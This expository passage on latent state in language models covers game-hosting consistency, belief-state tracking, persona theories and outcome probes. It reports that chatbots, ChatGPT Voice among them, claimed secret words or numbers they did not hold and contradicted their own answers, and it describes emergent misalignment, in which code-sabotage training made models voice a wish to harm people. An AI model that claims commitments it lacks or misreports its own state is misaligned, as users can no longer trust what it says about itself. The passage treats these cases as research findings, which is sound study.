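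In a longer game, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing its secret object with others in size, weight and so on. It finished only 13.5% of games without contradicting itself. When they told the model the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still finished only 27.5% without a contradiction. The lack of a stable secret, which they blame for the failures, therefore can't be the main cause.

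They also tried a magician's routine in which the guesser has the chatbot think of four numbers, shuffle and discard them in a set order, and check that the last one matches a number set aside earlier. The best model without written reasoning got a match 26% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1, with written reasoning, got one in all 150 trials. This doesn't show that the chatbot had four numbers in mind from the start, because its earlier replies followed a fixed script and it could have chosen the numbers at the last question and worked through every step then.

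### The Hangman theorem, premise by premise

In Hangman, the host chooses a word and shows a blank for each letter, and the guesser names letters for the host to fill in. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof, with five premises, that a plain chatbot cannot be a proper host.

1. The host's reply $y_t$ depends only on the public conversation $H_{t-1}$, the latest message $x_t$ and fresh randomness, so $y_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid H_{t-1},x_t)$. They call such a host a public-only chat agent.
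2. For each secret word $s$, the rules allow exactly one correct reply, $R(s,H_{t-1},x_t)$.
3. Until the game gives the secret away, at least one other word also fits the conversation. This is *public underdetermination*.
4. If two words $s$ and $s'$ still fit, the guesser can ask something to which their correct replies differ.
5. All the host's replies must be correct for one fixed secret. This is *hidden-state consistency*.

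Suppose the board shows "_ o _", both "dog" and "fox" still fit, and the guesser names the letter D. If the secret is "dog", the host must fill in the D. If the secret is "fox", it must say there is no D. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so by the first premise each reply has the same probability in both cases. One distribution can't give probability 1 to both replies. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no public-only agent can guarantee both public underdetermination and hidden-state consistency.

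### A host that always picks the same word

A model could play every game of Hangman as if the word were "planet". Such a model is a public-only agent, because its replies depend only on the conversation. Those replies are all correct for one fixed secret, and other words still fit the conversation until late in the game. The model therefore has both properties as Baldelli and colleagues define them, so the theorem is false as stated.

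The argument has a gap where it compares a game whose secret is "dog" with an identical game whose secret is "fox". A host that always plays "planet" has no second game to compare. The argument does prove a weaker claim, stated within the proof, that consistency must fail "for some secret", so no single public-only host can play correctly for every word the rules allow.

The theorem rules out consistent play altogether only if it also assumes that the host chooses its word at random. Two games with the same conversation so far can then have different secrets, so something outside the conversation must record which secret the host chose. Varying the word isn't enough, because a host with no private state could do that by counting the letters in the guesser's opening message and using the total to pick from a word list stored in its weights.

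A secret can persist in a model's weights without any private state. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about a different secret word. The word never appeared in the training conversations or the prompt, so each model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give. No model revealed its word when asked directly, but a second model that read the hints could name the word within ten attempts for 95% of the versions. The hint-giving models would fail as Hangman hosts, because their training also taught them to reject correct guesses.

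Ordinary models have milder habits of the same kind. Baldelli and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B chose "planet" more than any other word, while the smaller GPT-OSS model tended to choose "python". A secret stored in the weights causes no difficulty for someone who resamples from a prefix, because the eventual probability is defined for a fixed model. If the model always chooses "planet", every continuation will end with "planet".

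### Forking the game

Baldelli and colleagues also tested real models. After four turns of a game, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the host to reveal its secret. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word. The five words they tried all fit the game so far, and one of them was the revealed word. A host passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the rest. They tested four open models on two tasks, Hangman and a medical exercise in which the host plays a patient with an undisclosed condition, and ran 50 games for each combination of host, model and task.

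| Host | Passed, Hangman | Passed, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Four memory systems that retrieve earlier conversation | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Model that keeps all its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Model with private notes, rewritten after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The ranges cover the four models. In Hangman, the results clearly depended on private state. The notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the number needed to keep all the reasoning. Letting the model decide when to update the notes worked less well. With GPT-OSS 120B, forking after two, six or eight turns gave similar results.

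The diagnosis results are less clear. Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of the time with any method, often because it named the condition during the conversation, which counts as a failure even if its notes were correct. GPT-OSS 120B passed half of its games with a memory system that had never stored the condition. It strongly favored sarcoidosis, and a model that always favors the same condition can pass this test without private state.

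The commercial chatbots of November 2025 had the same trouble with Hangman. According to its reasoning summary, Gemini 3 chose "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the user asked in the next turn whether there was an A, the summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. ChatGPT and Claude also played along, then conceded when questioned that they had no word. That concession is weak evidence on its own, because the user had asked them to admit it.

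A model that writes its secret in the text doesn't need private state to keep track of it. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) forked games of twenty questions in which the model had to write its chosen object in every reply. When nothing was at stake, none of the three models denied all the candidates. The measure doesn't count games in which a model said yes to more than one candidate.

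### Playing correctly without a secret

The host of a word-guessing game can play without a mistake even if it has no secret word. Suppose "dog" and "fox" are the only words allowed. An honest host picks one at random before the game and writes it down. At every turn, a *sampling host* instead draws a word at random from those that fit the game so far, replies as if that word were the secret, and then forgets it.

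The guesser first names O. Both words have an O in the middle, so both hosts show "_ o _". The guesser then names D. The honest host fills it in if its word is "dog", and the sampling host draws again and fills it in if it draws "dog". Both events have probability 1/2. After that reply only one word fits, and both hosts will reveal it at the end, so each of the two possible transcripts has probability 1/2 for either host. If the sampling host drew "fox" for the first question and "dog" for the second, nobody can tell, because "dog" would have produced the same first reply.

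The same holds for any number of words. For both hosts, the probability of reply $r$ to message $x$ after conversation $H$ is

$$P(r\mid H,x)=\sum_{s\,:\,R(s,H,x)=r}P(s\mid H)$$

By the chain rule, the probability of a transcript is the product of these probabilities over all turns, so each transcript is equally likely with either host. This requires the sampling host to draw each word with the right probability. If the honest host picks "dog" 70% of the time and another word otherwise, the sampling host must also pick "dog" 70% of the time as long as both words fit.

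No collection of finished games can therefore distinguish the two hosts, but branching can. If we copy the game ten times after the board shows "_ o _" and ask for the word in each copy, the honest host names the same word every time. The sampling host does so with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. The copies must include the honest host's notes, because if we copy only the visible conversation, the honest host has to choose a new word in each copy and looks just like the sampling host.

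Agreement between branches also doesn't prove that the host has private state, because a host with a fixed favorite would give the same answer in every branch. Starting new games with the same opening message distinguishes these two explanations.

| Host | Word in new games with the same opening | Word in branches of one game |
|---|---|---|
| Honest host with private notes | Varies | Stays the same |
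| Sampling host | Varies | Varies |
| Host that always plays "dog" | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Even an ideal sampling host would usually fail the fork test by Baldelli and colleagues. If five words fit and all are equally likely, the host says yes to the revealed word with probability 0.2 and no to all four others with probability 0.8⁴. It passes about 8% of the time, which is within the range that plain models achieved in Hangman. A model can therefore score low even if it plays consistently in each branch. The errors of real models looked different, though. The plain GPT-OSS 120B failed mostly by saying yes to the revealed word and at least one other, which an ideal sampling host would do in only 12% of games.

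With either host, when the board shows "_ o _", a forecaster who sees only the conversation should assign a probability of 0.5 to the game ending with "dog", which gives the lowest possible expected squared error, 0.25. If the host is the honest one, the forecaster can reduce that error to zero by reading the host's notes. The sampling host has no notes to read, and the ending is still undecided.

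### Number-guessing games

In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) studied how closely real assistants come to this ideal, using the game of Bulls and Cows. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. For each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many others are in the number but in the wrong place. If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 scores "+4". There are 27,216 possible numbers, few enough for a computer to list all those that fit the answers so far.

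In November 2026, ChatGPT Voice, OpenAI's spoken assistant, played five number-guessing games as the player who picks the number. Each guess was chosen at random from the numbers that fit all the earlier answers, so "+5, you win" was always a consistent reply. The assistant claimed in every game to have picked a number, but it never gave that reply. It contradicted itself in all five games, first at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. In the fourth game, only 73685 fit its first six answers, yet it answered "+2" to that guess. When asked for its number at the end, it named one that contradicted most of its answers in four games and said it had forgotten in the other.

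Up to the first contradiction, the answers narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would. An observer who stopped after three turns would have seen nothing wrong. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated hosts that respect the earlier answers on some turns and ignore them on others. By turn 5, a host that always ignored them had contradicted itself in 79% of games, and even one that respected them on 95% of turns had done so in 12%. The simulated host that best matched ChatGPT Voice respected them on only about 30% of turns. That figure is imprecise because it comes from five games, played in one language on one account, but a rate of 80% or more is unlikely.

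The sampling host, by contrast, never contradicted itself, and the guesser needed an average of 5.92 guesses to beat it, the same as for an honest host. But a host with no secret can still play unfairly by always choosing the answer that leaves the most numbers possible. This raised the average to 8.37 guesses without any contradictions.

Their remedy, Commit-Score-Reveal, takes the secret away from the model:

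1. Before the first guess, a server draws the number and a long random string, called a salt, and stores both where the model can't read them.
2. The server publishes a fingerprint of the two, computed with the hash function SHA-256. The fingerprint is easy to check but practically impossible to reverse. Without the salt, a guesser could simply compute the fingerprints of all 27,216 numbers.
3. Ordinary code scores each guess, and the model only reports the score.
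4. At the end, the server reveals the number and the salt, and the guesser checks that they produce the same fingerprint.

The fingerprint proves that the number was fixed from the start, which no transcript can do. The model could still misreport a score, but the guesser can catch this by rescoring every guess at the end. In a spoken game, the assistant would read out only the first eight characters of the fingerprint. A dishonest server could find a different number and salt that match those eight characters in about four billion attempts, which is feasible for a computer. The guesser therefore also needs to see the full fingerprint on screen. Kocakir and Ugurdag have not yet tried the method in live games.

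### The cost of doing without private state

A sampling host for "dog" and "fox" has only two words to consider. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, prove a general result about how the work grows. They consider any generator that passes up to $k$ bits of private state from each token to the next. Another generator, which sees only the visible prefix, can produce nearly the same distribution of texts, but it needs roughly $2^k$ times as much computation per token. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the size of the circuit for each token is at most

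$$O\!\left(\frac{n^3\,V\,2^k}{\delta}\left[B+\log^3\frac{n\,V\,2^k}{\delta}\right]\right)$$

where $B$ is the size of the original generator's circuit and $\delta$ is the permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of texts.

The simulation goes through the visible prefix from the beginning to estimate the generator's private state. At each position, it runs many copies of the original generator, with private states drawn from its current estimate, and discards the copies whose token differs from the one in the text. The states of the remaining copies show which private states are plausible given the text. At the end of the prefix, it draws one of these states, uses it to generate the next token, and then discards it. It starts again from the beginning of the text for each later token.

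A choice between two words takes one bit. A number in Bulls and Cows takes 15, which makes $2^k$ about 33,000. For a 128-bit encryption key, $2^k$ is about $3\times10^{38}$, far beyond any computer. A small secret therefore adds little to the kinds of text that a system can feasibly produce, while a large one may add a great deal. Arnon and colleagues prove that estimating an unknown distribution over the private states from independent samples takes a number of samples proportional to $2^k$. They do not prove that every simulation needs this much computation, and a different kind of simulation might avoid the estimation.

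The theorem shows that such a simulator exists, not that any language model works this way, and ChatGPT Voice's contradictions suggest that it did not work this way. The simulator also reproduces only the visible texts. It would name different words in different branches of the same game, as the sampling host does.

The procedure also suggests how to resample a text when the observer has the model but not its private notes. The observer would draw many possible sets of notes, keep those that make the visible text likely, and continue the text from each. The estimate then averages over what the notes might contain. Continuing with empty notes could give the wrong probabilities.

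## Inferring a latent state or persona from the text so far

When a model keeps no private notes, an observer can average over the possible values of a latent variable, such as the topic or the kind of person writing, instead of over the possible contents of the notes. The observer estimates how probable each value is given the prefix and uses those probabilities to forecast the ending.

### Two possible writers

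Suppose every text comes from one of two writers. A careful writer produces 90% of the texts, and 5% of these contain a false claim. A careless writer produces the other 10%, and 60% of these contain one. Before reading a text, an observer should put the chance that it contains a false claim at 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.105.

The text then opens with a sweeping statement that cites no source. The careless writer opens 40% of texts this way and the careful writer 10%, so such an opening is four times as likely from the careless writer. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the writer is careless by this ratio, raising them from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. The predicted probability of a false claim rises to 0.31 × 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.05, or about 22%.

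In general, the observer predicts under each latent state $z$ and weights each prediction by the probability of that state given the prefix:

$$q(x_{\le t})=\sum_z P(z\mid x_{\le t})\;P(f(Y)=1\mid z,\,x_{\le t})$$

$$P(z\mid x_{\le t})\propto P(z)\,P(x_{\le t}\mid z)$$

The example uses the same 5% and 60% before and after the sentence, which assumes that, given the writer, the sentence does not change the forecast. The assumption fails if the sweeping statement is false, because the chance of a false claim is then 1 whoever wrote it. It also fails if the sentence introduces a subject that even the careful writer often gets wrong. The full formula still holds in these cases, but it needs a separate forecast for every combination of writer and prefix, which is about as hard to obtain as $q$ itself.

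The forecast falls to 8.8% in the 87% of texts that open differently, so its average over all texts remains 10.5%, as the martingale property requires. Under the shortcut, a second sentence of the same kind would raise the forecast to 40% and a third to 53%, but no number of them could raise it above 60%. Even knowing the writer for certain would remove only 29% of the initial variance in the outcome.

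### Hidden Markov models

The writer in this example never changes, but the topic or mood of a real text often does. A *hidden Markov model* allows the hidden state to change. It consists of a probability of starting in each state, a probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a probability of producing each token in each state. Each token and the next state depend only on the current state, so someone who knew the current state could ignore the earlier text when forecasting what comes next.

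The observer sees only the tokens, and so keeps a probability for every state. This list of probabilities is the observer's *belief state*. Each new token changes it in three steps:

1. For each state, add up the probabilities of all the ways to arrive there: the old probability of each state times the probability of moving from it.
2. Multiply each result by the probability of the observed token in that state.
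3. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

With $b$ for the belief, $T_{ij}$ for the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $E_j(x)$ for the probability of token $x$ in state $j$, the rule is

$$b_t(j)=\frac{E_j(x_t)\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}}{\sum_k E_k(x_t)\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ik}}$$

Suppose the other writer has a 10% chance of taking over before each new sentence. After the sweeping statement, the probability that the careless writer is writing is 0.31, and step 1 raises it to 0.35. If the next sentence gives a well-sourced figure, and the careful writer is four times as likely as the careless one to write it, steps 2 and 3 lower the probability to 0.12. With no chance of a switch, the two sentences would have canceled out, returning the probability to 0.10.

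### Fitting one to a language model

Forecasting the end of a text also requires knowing how likely a text continuing from each state is to have the property. One can calculate these probabilities by averaging backwards from the end, as in the story about the hotel and the spaceship. This is infeasible for a language model but feasible for a hidden Markov model, because it requires only one number for each state and position.

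The TRACE method by Weng and colleagues applies this to an ordinary language model:

1. Sample 10 million texts from the language model and fit a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states to them. For GPT-2 Large, this took about 20 hours on one graphics processor.
2. Train a simple classifier that gives each token $x$ in the vocabulary a weight $w(x)$ between 0 and 1. The score of a whole text is the product of its weights. If the attribute is "not toxic", insults get low weights.
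3. Work backwards once to find the expected product of the remaining weights for each state and position.
4. As the language model writes, update the belief state and compute

$$\Big(\prod_{i\le t}w(x_i)\Big)\sum_z P(z\mid x_{\le t})\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i>t}w(x_i)\,\Big|\,z\Big]$$

The product in front scores the text so far, and the sum applies the mixture formula to the rest. TRACE multiplies each candidate token's probability by the result and rescales, which favors tokens likely to lead to a text with the attribute. With GPT-2 Large, the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 25% to 3%, and generation took about 10% longer.

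The calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model, which is only an approximation of the language model. If two prefixes lead to the same belief over the 4,096 states, the method makes the same forecast for the rest of the text, even if the language model would continue them differently. Fitting the hidden Markov model on more samples helped only slightly. For Gemma-2B, increasing the number of samples from one million to ten million lowered the average worst toxicity score from 0.195 to 0.189.

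The classifier is also much less accurate because it scores each word without its context. No weight exceeds 1, so "not stupid" can never score better than "stupid". Its error on toxicity, measured by cross-entropy, was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural network that reads the whole text.

TRACE's result can't be read as a literal probability either, because Weng and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the training scores to make the classifier stricter. With their settings for toxicity, a text with a 20% chance of being harmless gets a training target of about 0.00002. TRACE is good at choosing between next tokens, but the experiments do not show that its forecasts come true at the rates it predicts.

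### Whether transformers track hidden states

Training might teach a transformer to update a belief state, since an ideal predictor of text from a hidden Markov model needs one. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models they had chosen, so they could calculate the correct belief state for every prefix.

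One of these models, Mess3, has three states. A belief about which state it is in consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The correct beliefs for all possible prefixes form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the 64 activations in the transformer's last layer to the correct beliefs. Its predictions reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which prefix, the predictions collapsed to the center of the triangle.

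Activations that fit the beliefs might contain only next-token predictions. Testing for this requires prefixes that have the same next-token distribution but different distributions over later tokens. For example, a process might repeat 0, 1 and a random bit, with an observer who starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle. After either "01" or "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The token after that is certain to be 0 if the prefix was "01", but has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 if it was "10".

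A second experiment used a process with many such cases. The process generates two random bits, then a third that records whether they differ, and has 36 distinct belief states. The distances between beliefs decoded from the activations matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). For distances between next-token predictions, the $R^2$ was only 0.31. The transformer's activations therefore contained information about later tokens that was missing from its next-token distribution. Decoding this information required the activations of all layers together, possibly because the last layer can discard information that the next token doesn't depend on.

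Ordinary language is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known one. A 2-billion-parameter model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions formed a ring, and before each token there was a 5% chance of moving to a neighboring one. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone.

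A linear readout of the new model's activations identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance and 76% for an ideal observer who knew the first model's exact probabilities. The readout matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49, but a model trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore seems to come from recognizing how each direction affects recent words, and less of it from learning which direction tends to follow which. Separate evidence suggests that the new model did learn the ring. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange the eight directions in a circle, the true order best fit the model's average activations, which was not the case for the comparison models.

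The evidence from a larger model trained on ordinary text is weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that behave like a mixture of three or more extremes, as a belief over three or more states would. Thirteen groups looked promising. In five, the mixture predicted the next token better than any single feature, and none of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Only one of the five also gave a positive result when Levinson used it to steer the model. Its extremes seemed to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person, but its steering score was 0.42, not far above the best random group's 0.36. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

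### The persona selection model

Character is a latent variable of particular interest for chatbots because a dishonest or malicious character would affect many kinds of text. In *The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, February 2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on human text. In their account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to it.

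On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. This can explain emergent misalignment, a surprising result in which models trained to insert security flaws into code, without the user asking for them, also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who sabotages code is more likely than average to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the same code is no longer evidence of malice, and the broader change does not occur.

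Marks and colleagues also cite behavior that nobody seems to have trained for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why people crave sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. In GPT-4o, a feature that controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. This suggests the training used an existing representation of such characters.

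Some of the evidence is easier to explain with the theory afterwards than to predict from it. Marks and colleagues attribute a model's claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 to imperfect simulation of the Assistant. That may be correct, but if bad simulation can explain unhumanlike behavior, few observations could count against the theory. Marks and colleagues also point out that representations from the initial training may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make them look more important than they are.

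Other results suggest that the Assistant's traits also affect text outside the Assistant's own turns. In one test, the user said they would give the Assistant a harmless task if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails, but the message stopped before giving the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations of this test, the model that Sonnet 4.5 was built from typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

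Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The possibilities they consider range from an underlying model that has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant to a neutral simulator in which all the goals belong to the character. They think a stricter claim, that later training only updates the probabilities of different characters, is probably too strong.

### Persona vectors

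To use character for forecasting, an observer needs to measure it before the reply exists. Chen and colleagues proposed *persona vectors* for this in 2025. Their method, also used in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), is to collect replies that show a trait and replies that do not, average the activations in each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space. The position of new activations along this direction serves as a score for the trait, and the activations at the end of a prompt give a score before the model writes anything.

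In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) computed such scores for a chatbot based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For each trait, another model generated 25 system prompts (standing instructions for the chatbot) with target levels for the trait from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Fit between requested level and score ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, humor, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
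| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.34 |

These figures are weaker evidence about forecasting than they seem, because Karny and colleagues compared the scores with the level the prompt requested rather than with the replies that followed. An observer could learn the requested level by reading the prompt. Karny and colleagues also chose which layer to read by its fit on the same kind of prompts, which somewhat inflates the fit. Shorter prompts got more extreme scores even when the content was equivalent. The weak result for hallucination is plausible, because a model may make things up when nobody asked it to.

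A persona vector is most useful for traits that vary. Zeng and colleagues examined 53 traits in two open models and found that between 24 and 29 of them, depending on the model, were already strong without steering. These included all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented. An observer can forecast such traits without looking at the activations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples of "evil" replies, so the extraction method could not produce a vector for that trait. But a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model worked, so a failure to extract a vector does not mean that the trait is absent.

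### Drift along the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how close a model was to its usual character and compared this with its later behavior. They prompted three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 roles, including consultants, ghosts and bards. They subtracted the average activations during role-play from the average during normal replies to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis is the measure of closeness. Applying the axis to models without assistant training made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants, so the direction seems to exist before that training.

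In a study of drift, other AI models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the tested models. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though no one was trying to manipulate them.

The word "drift" suggests a gradual process, but the position depended mostly on the latest message. A regression on the content of the user's message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis with an $R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77. It predicted the change from the previous reply with an $R^2$ of only 0.10. An observer can therefore forecast the character of the next reply fairly well without looking inside the model. (Earlier turns still matter, because they influence what the user writes.)

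Harm was harder to predict. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges in which the model answered a harmless question in some role, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The model's position during the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the second message at 0.39 to 0.52, which corresponds to 15% to 27% of the variation. Positions near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Positions far from it were ambiguous, because playing an angel moved the model about as far as playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

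### Different personas can fit the same text

Even a perfect forecast would not prove that the persona it is based on is real, because different latent variables can produce the same text with the same probabilities. For example, one observer may believe that the careless writer produces 10% of the texts, while another believes that this writer produces 20% but is less careless. Both observers could predict the same probability of an error.

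| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Texts by the careless writer | 10% | 20% |
| Sweeping opening, careless writer | 40% | 33% |
| Sweeping opening, careful writer | 10% | 8% |
| False claim, careless writer | 60% | 40.2% |
| False claim, careful writer | 5% | 3.1% |
| Forecast of a false claim before reading | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Forecast after a sweeping opening | 21.9% | 21.9% |
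| Probability that the writer is careless after a sweeping opening | 31% | 51% |

The observers make identical forecasts whether or not the text opens with a sweeping statement, but they disagree about who probably wrote it. More data could distinguish their accounts. If a text has two places where such a statement could appear, the first observer expects 2.5% of texts to have one in both places, and the second expects 2.7%. But this assumes that the sentences are independent given the writer, and without that assumption, other accounts can also fit the data.

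A similar problem affects directions in the activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that some changes to the activations may not affect the output. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activations into a change in the output scores. If $Jv_0=0$ for some direction $v_0$, then $J(v+v_0)=Jv$, so for small changes, adding $v$ or $v+v_0$ has the same effect. Infinitely many vectors could then represent a trait equally well.

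They tested this with five traits in two models. Adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector changed the measured trait by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which they count as negligible. In one case, two methods of finding a sentiment vector produced vectors that pointed in broadly opposite directions but had similar effects. The effects would also be similar if neither vector changed the sentiment much, so this result is not decisive.

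### What interventions add

Accounts that match on every forecast can still differ on what would happen if someone changed the latent variable. If the careful writer took over the careless one's work, the first observer would expect false claims in 5% of texts and the second in 3.1%. Intervening can therefore provide evidence that passive observation cannot.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, made this kind of prediction for personas. Bayes' rule becomes a sum if one takes the logarithm of the odds. For the two writers, the prior contributes ln(1/9) = −2.20 and the sweeping statement adds ln 4 = 1.39, which gives −0.81, or a probability of 0.31. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in a prompt add evidence for a persona, while steering the activations shifts the prior. If $N$ is the number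 of examples and $m$ is the strength of the steering, then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{persona})}{1-P(\text{persona})}=b+am+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers by a character such as a psychopath or a narcissist, steered it toward or away from that character, and measured the probability that its next yes-or-no answer would match. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.98 on average over five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes for the persona to become more likely than not.

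The main evidence for a latent persona here is that steering and examples have additive effects on the log-odds. A given amount of steering shifts the log-odds by about the same amount whether the model has seen few examples or many. Perfect Bayesian reasoning would give independent examples equal weight, but the exponent in the formula gives later ones less, so the result is not evidence of such reasoning. The formula also has four adjustable constants, works only for moderate steering, and describes averages better than individual answers. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

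Lu and colleagues prevented the model's activations from moving too far from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis. They tested this with prompts that assign the model a role to elicit harmful answers. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with almost no loss on tests of knowledge, math and following instructions. Position on the axis therefore influences harmful behavior rather than merely resulting from it.

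Venkatesh and Kurapath's result also limits what such experiments can prove. If many directions have the same effect, a successful intervention shows that a direction influences the behavior, but not that the model represents the persona only there. Such an intervention also cannot determine whether "the Assistant" is one character or a convenient name for several tendencies that usually occur together.

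## Forecasts read from the model's internal activations

An *outcome probe* uses a model's activations to estimate directly how the text will end, such as whether the answer will be correct or how many tokens remain. Persona vectors, by contrast, score the activations for a character trait. The model already computes these activations as it processes the prefix, so a forecast from a trained probe takes almost no computation compared with generating a hundred continuations.

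However, a good forecast can come from something trivial in the prompt. Even if a probe has found something less trivial, it may not affect how the model writes.

### Building an outcome probe

Researchers usually build a probe in five steps:

1. Give the model many prompts and save its activations at a fixed position. The usual choice is the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole question but written nothing.
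2. Let the model finish each output, and label how it ended.
3. Fit a simple function from the activations to the labels.
4. Choose the settings, such as which layer to use, on separate data, then test the probe on new prompts.
5. Test it on a different kind of task without retraining it.

The function is usually linear. A large neural network trained on the activations might compute part of the answer itself, so success with a linear function is better evidence that the activations already contained the information.

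Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest versions. They find a direction $w$ in the same way as for a persona vector, by subtracting the average activations for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right. The score of a new question is the position of its activations $h$ along that direction:

$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

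Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The calculation takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. The probe worked fairly well with 160 trivia questions, and it did as well with 2,560 as with all 48,540. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability. To convert it to one, a researcher has to check how often answers with a given score are correct.

### One ending or many

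If the model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, a label from one sampled answer is either 1 or 0, and its standard error as an estimate of that chance is 0.46. Using the success rate over ten answers reduces the standard error to 0.14, and using a hundred answers reduces it to 0.05.

Single labels are noisy but unbiased. The expected squared error is still lowest when the forecast equals $q$, so training pushes the forecast toward $q$, though it takes more prompts for the noise to average out. With a budget of 1,000 answers, one answer to each of 1,000 prompts is usually better for training than ten answers to each of 100, because the probe trains on more prompts.

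Repeated answers to the same prompt are more valuable for testing. With only one answer per prompt, an AUC of 0.8 could come from a mediocre probe or from a perfect one limited by randomness in the answers. Sampling many answers lets a researcher compare the forecast directly with each prompt's success rate.

Some researchers avoid the noise by using greedy decoding, which gives each prompt a single fixed ending. The probe then forecasts the greedy ending instead of $q$, so a question with a 55% chance of a correct answer may get the same label as one with a 99% chance. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used greedy labels in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. For sampled text, they suggest either averaging the labels of about ten outputs per prompt or training the probe to predict the whole distribution.

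### Attributes and behaviors of a response

Dong and colleagues looked for six attributes in the activations at the end of the prompt:

- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a math solution
- the animal that a story would introduce
- the option that the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether that choice would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

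The experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the versions of them without chat training. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer.

The probes did better than chance on all six attributes, and better for the chat models than for the versions without chat training. They also beat chance when trained on one dataset and tested on another with the same task, such as two collections of math problems, though predictions of length and step counts became less accurate. The chat models' own estimates were much worse. When prompted for the length of their answer in advance, most gave numbers only weakly related to the actual length.

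Some of these forecasts covered only a short span of text. In the story task, the model wrote a single sentence, and in the multiple-choice task, the model was prompted to give a one-sentence explanation before its answer.

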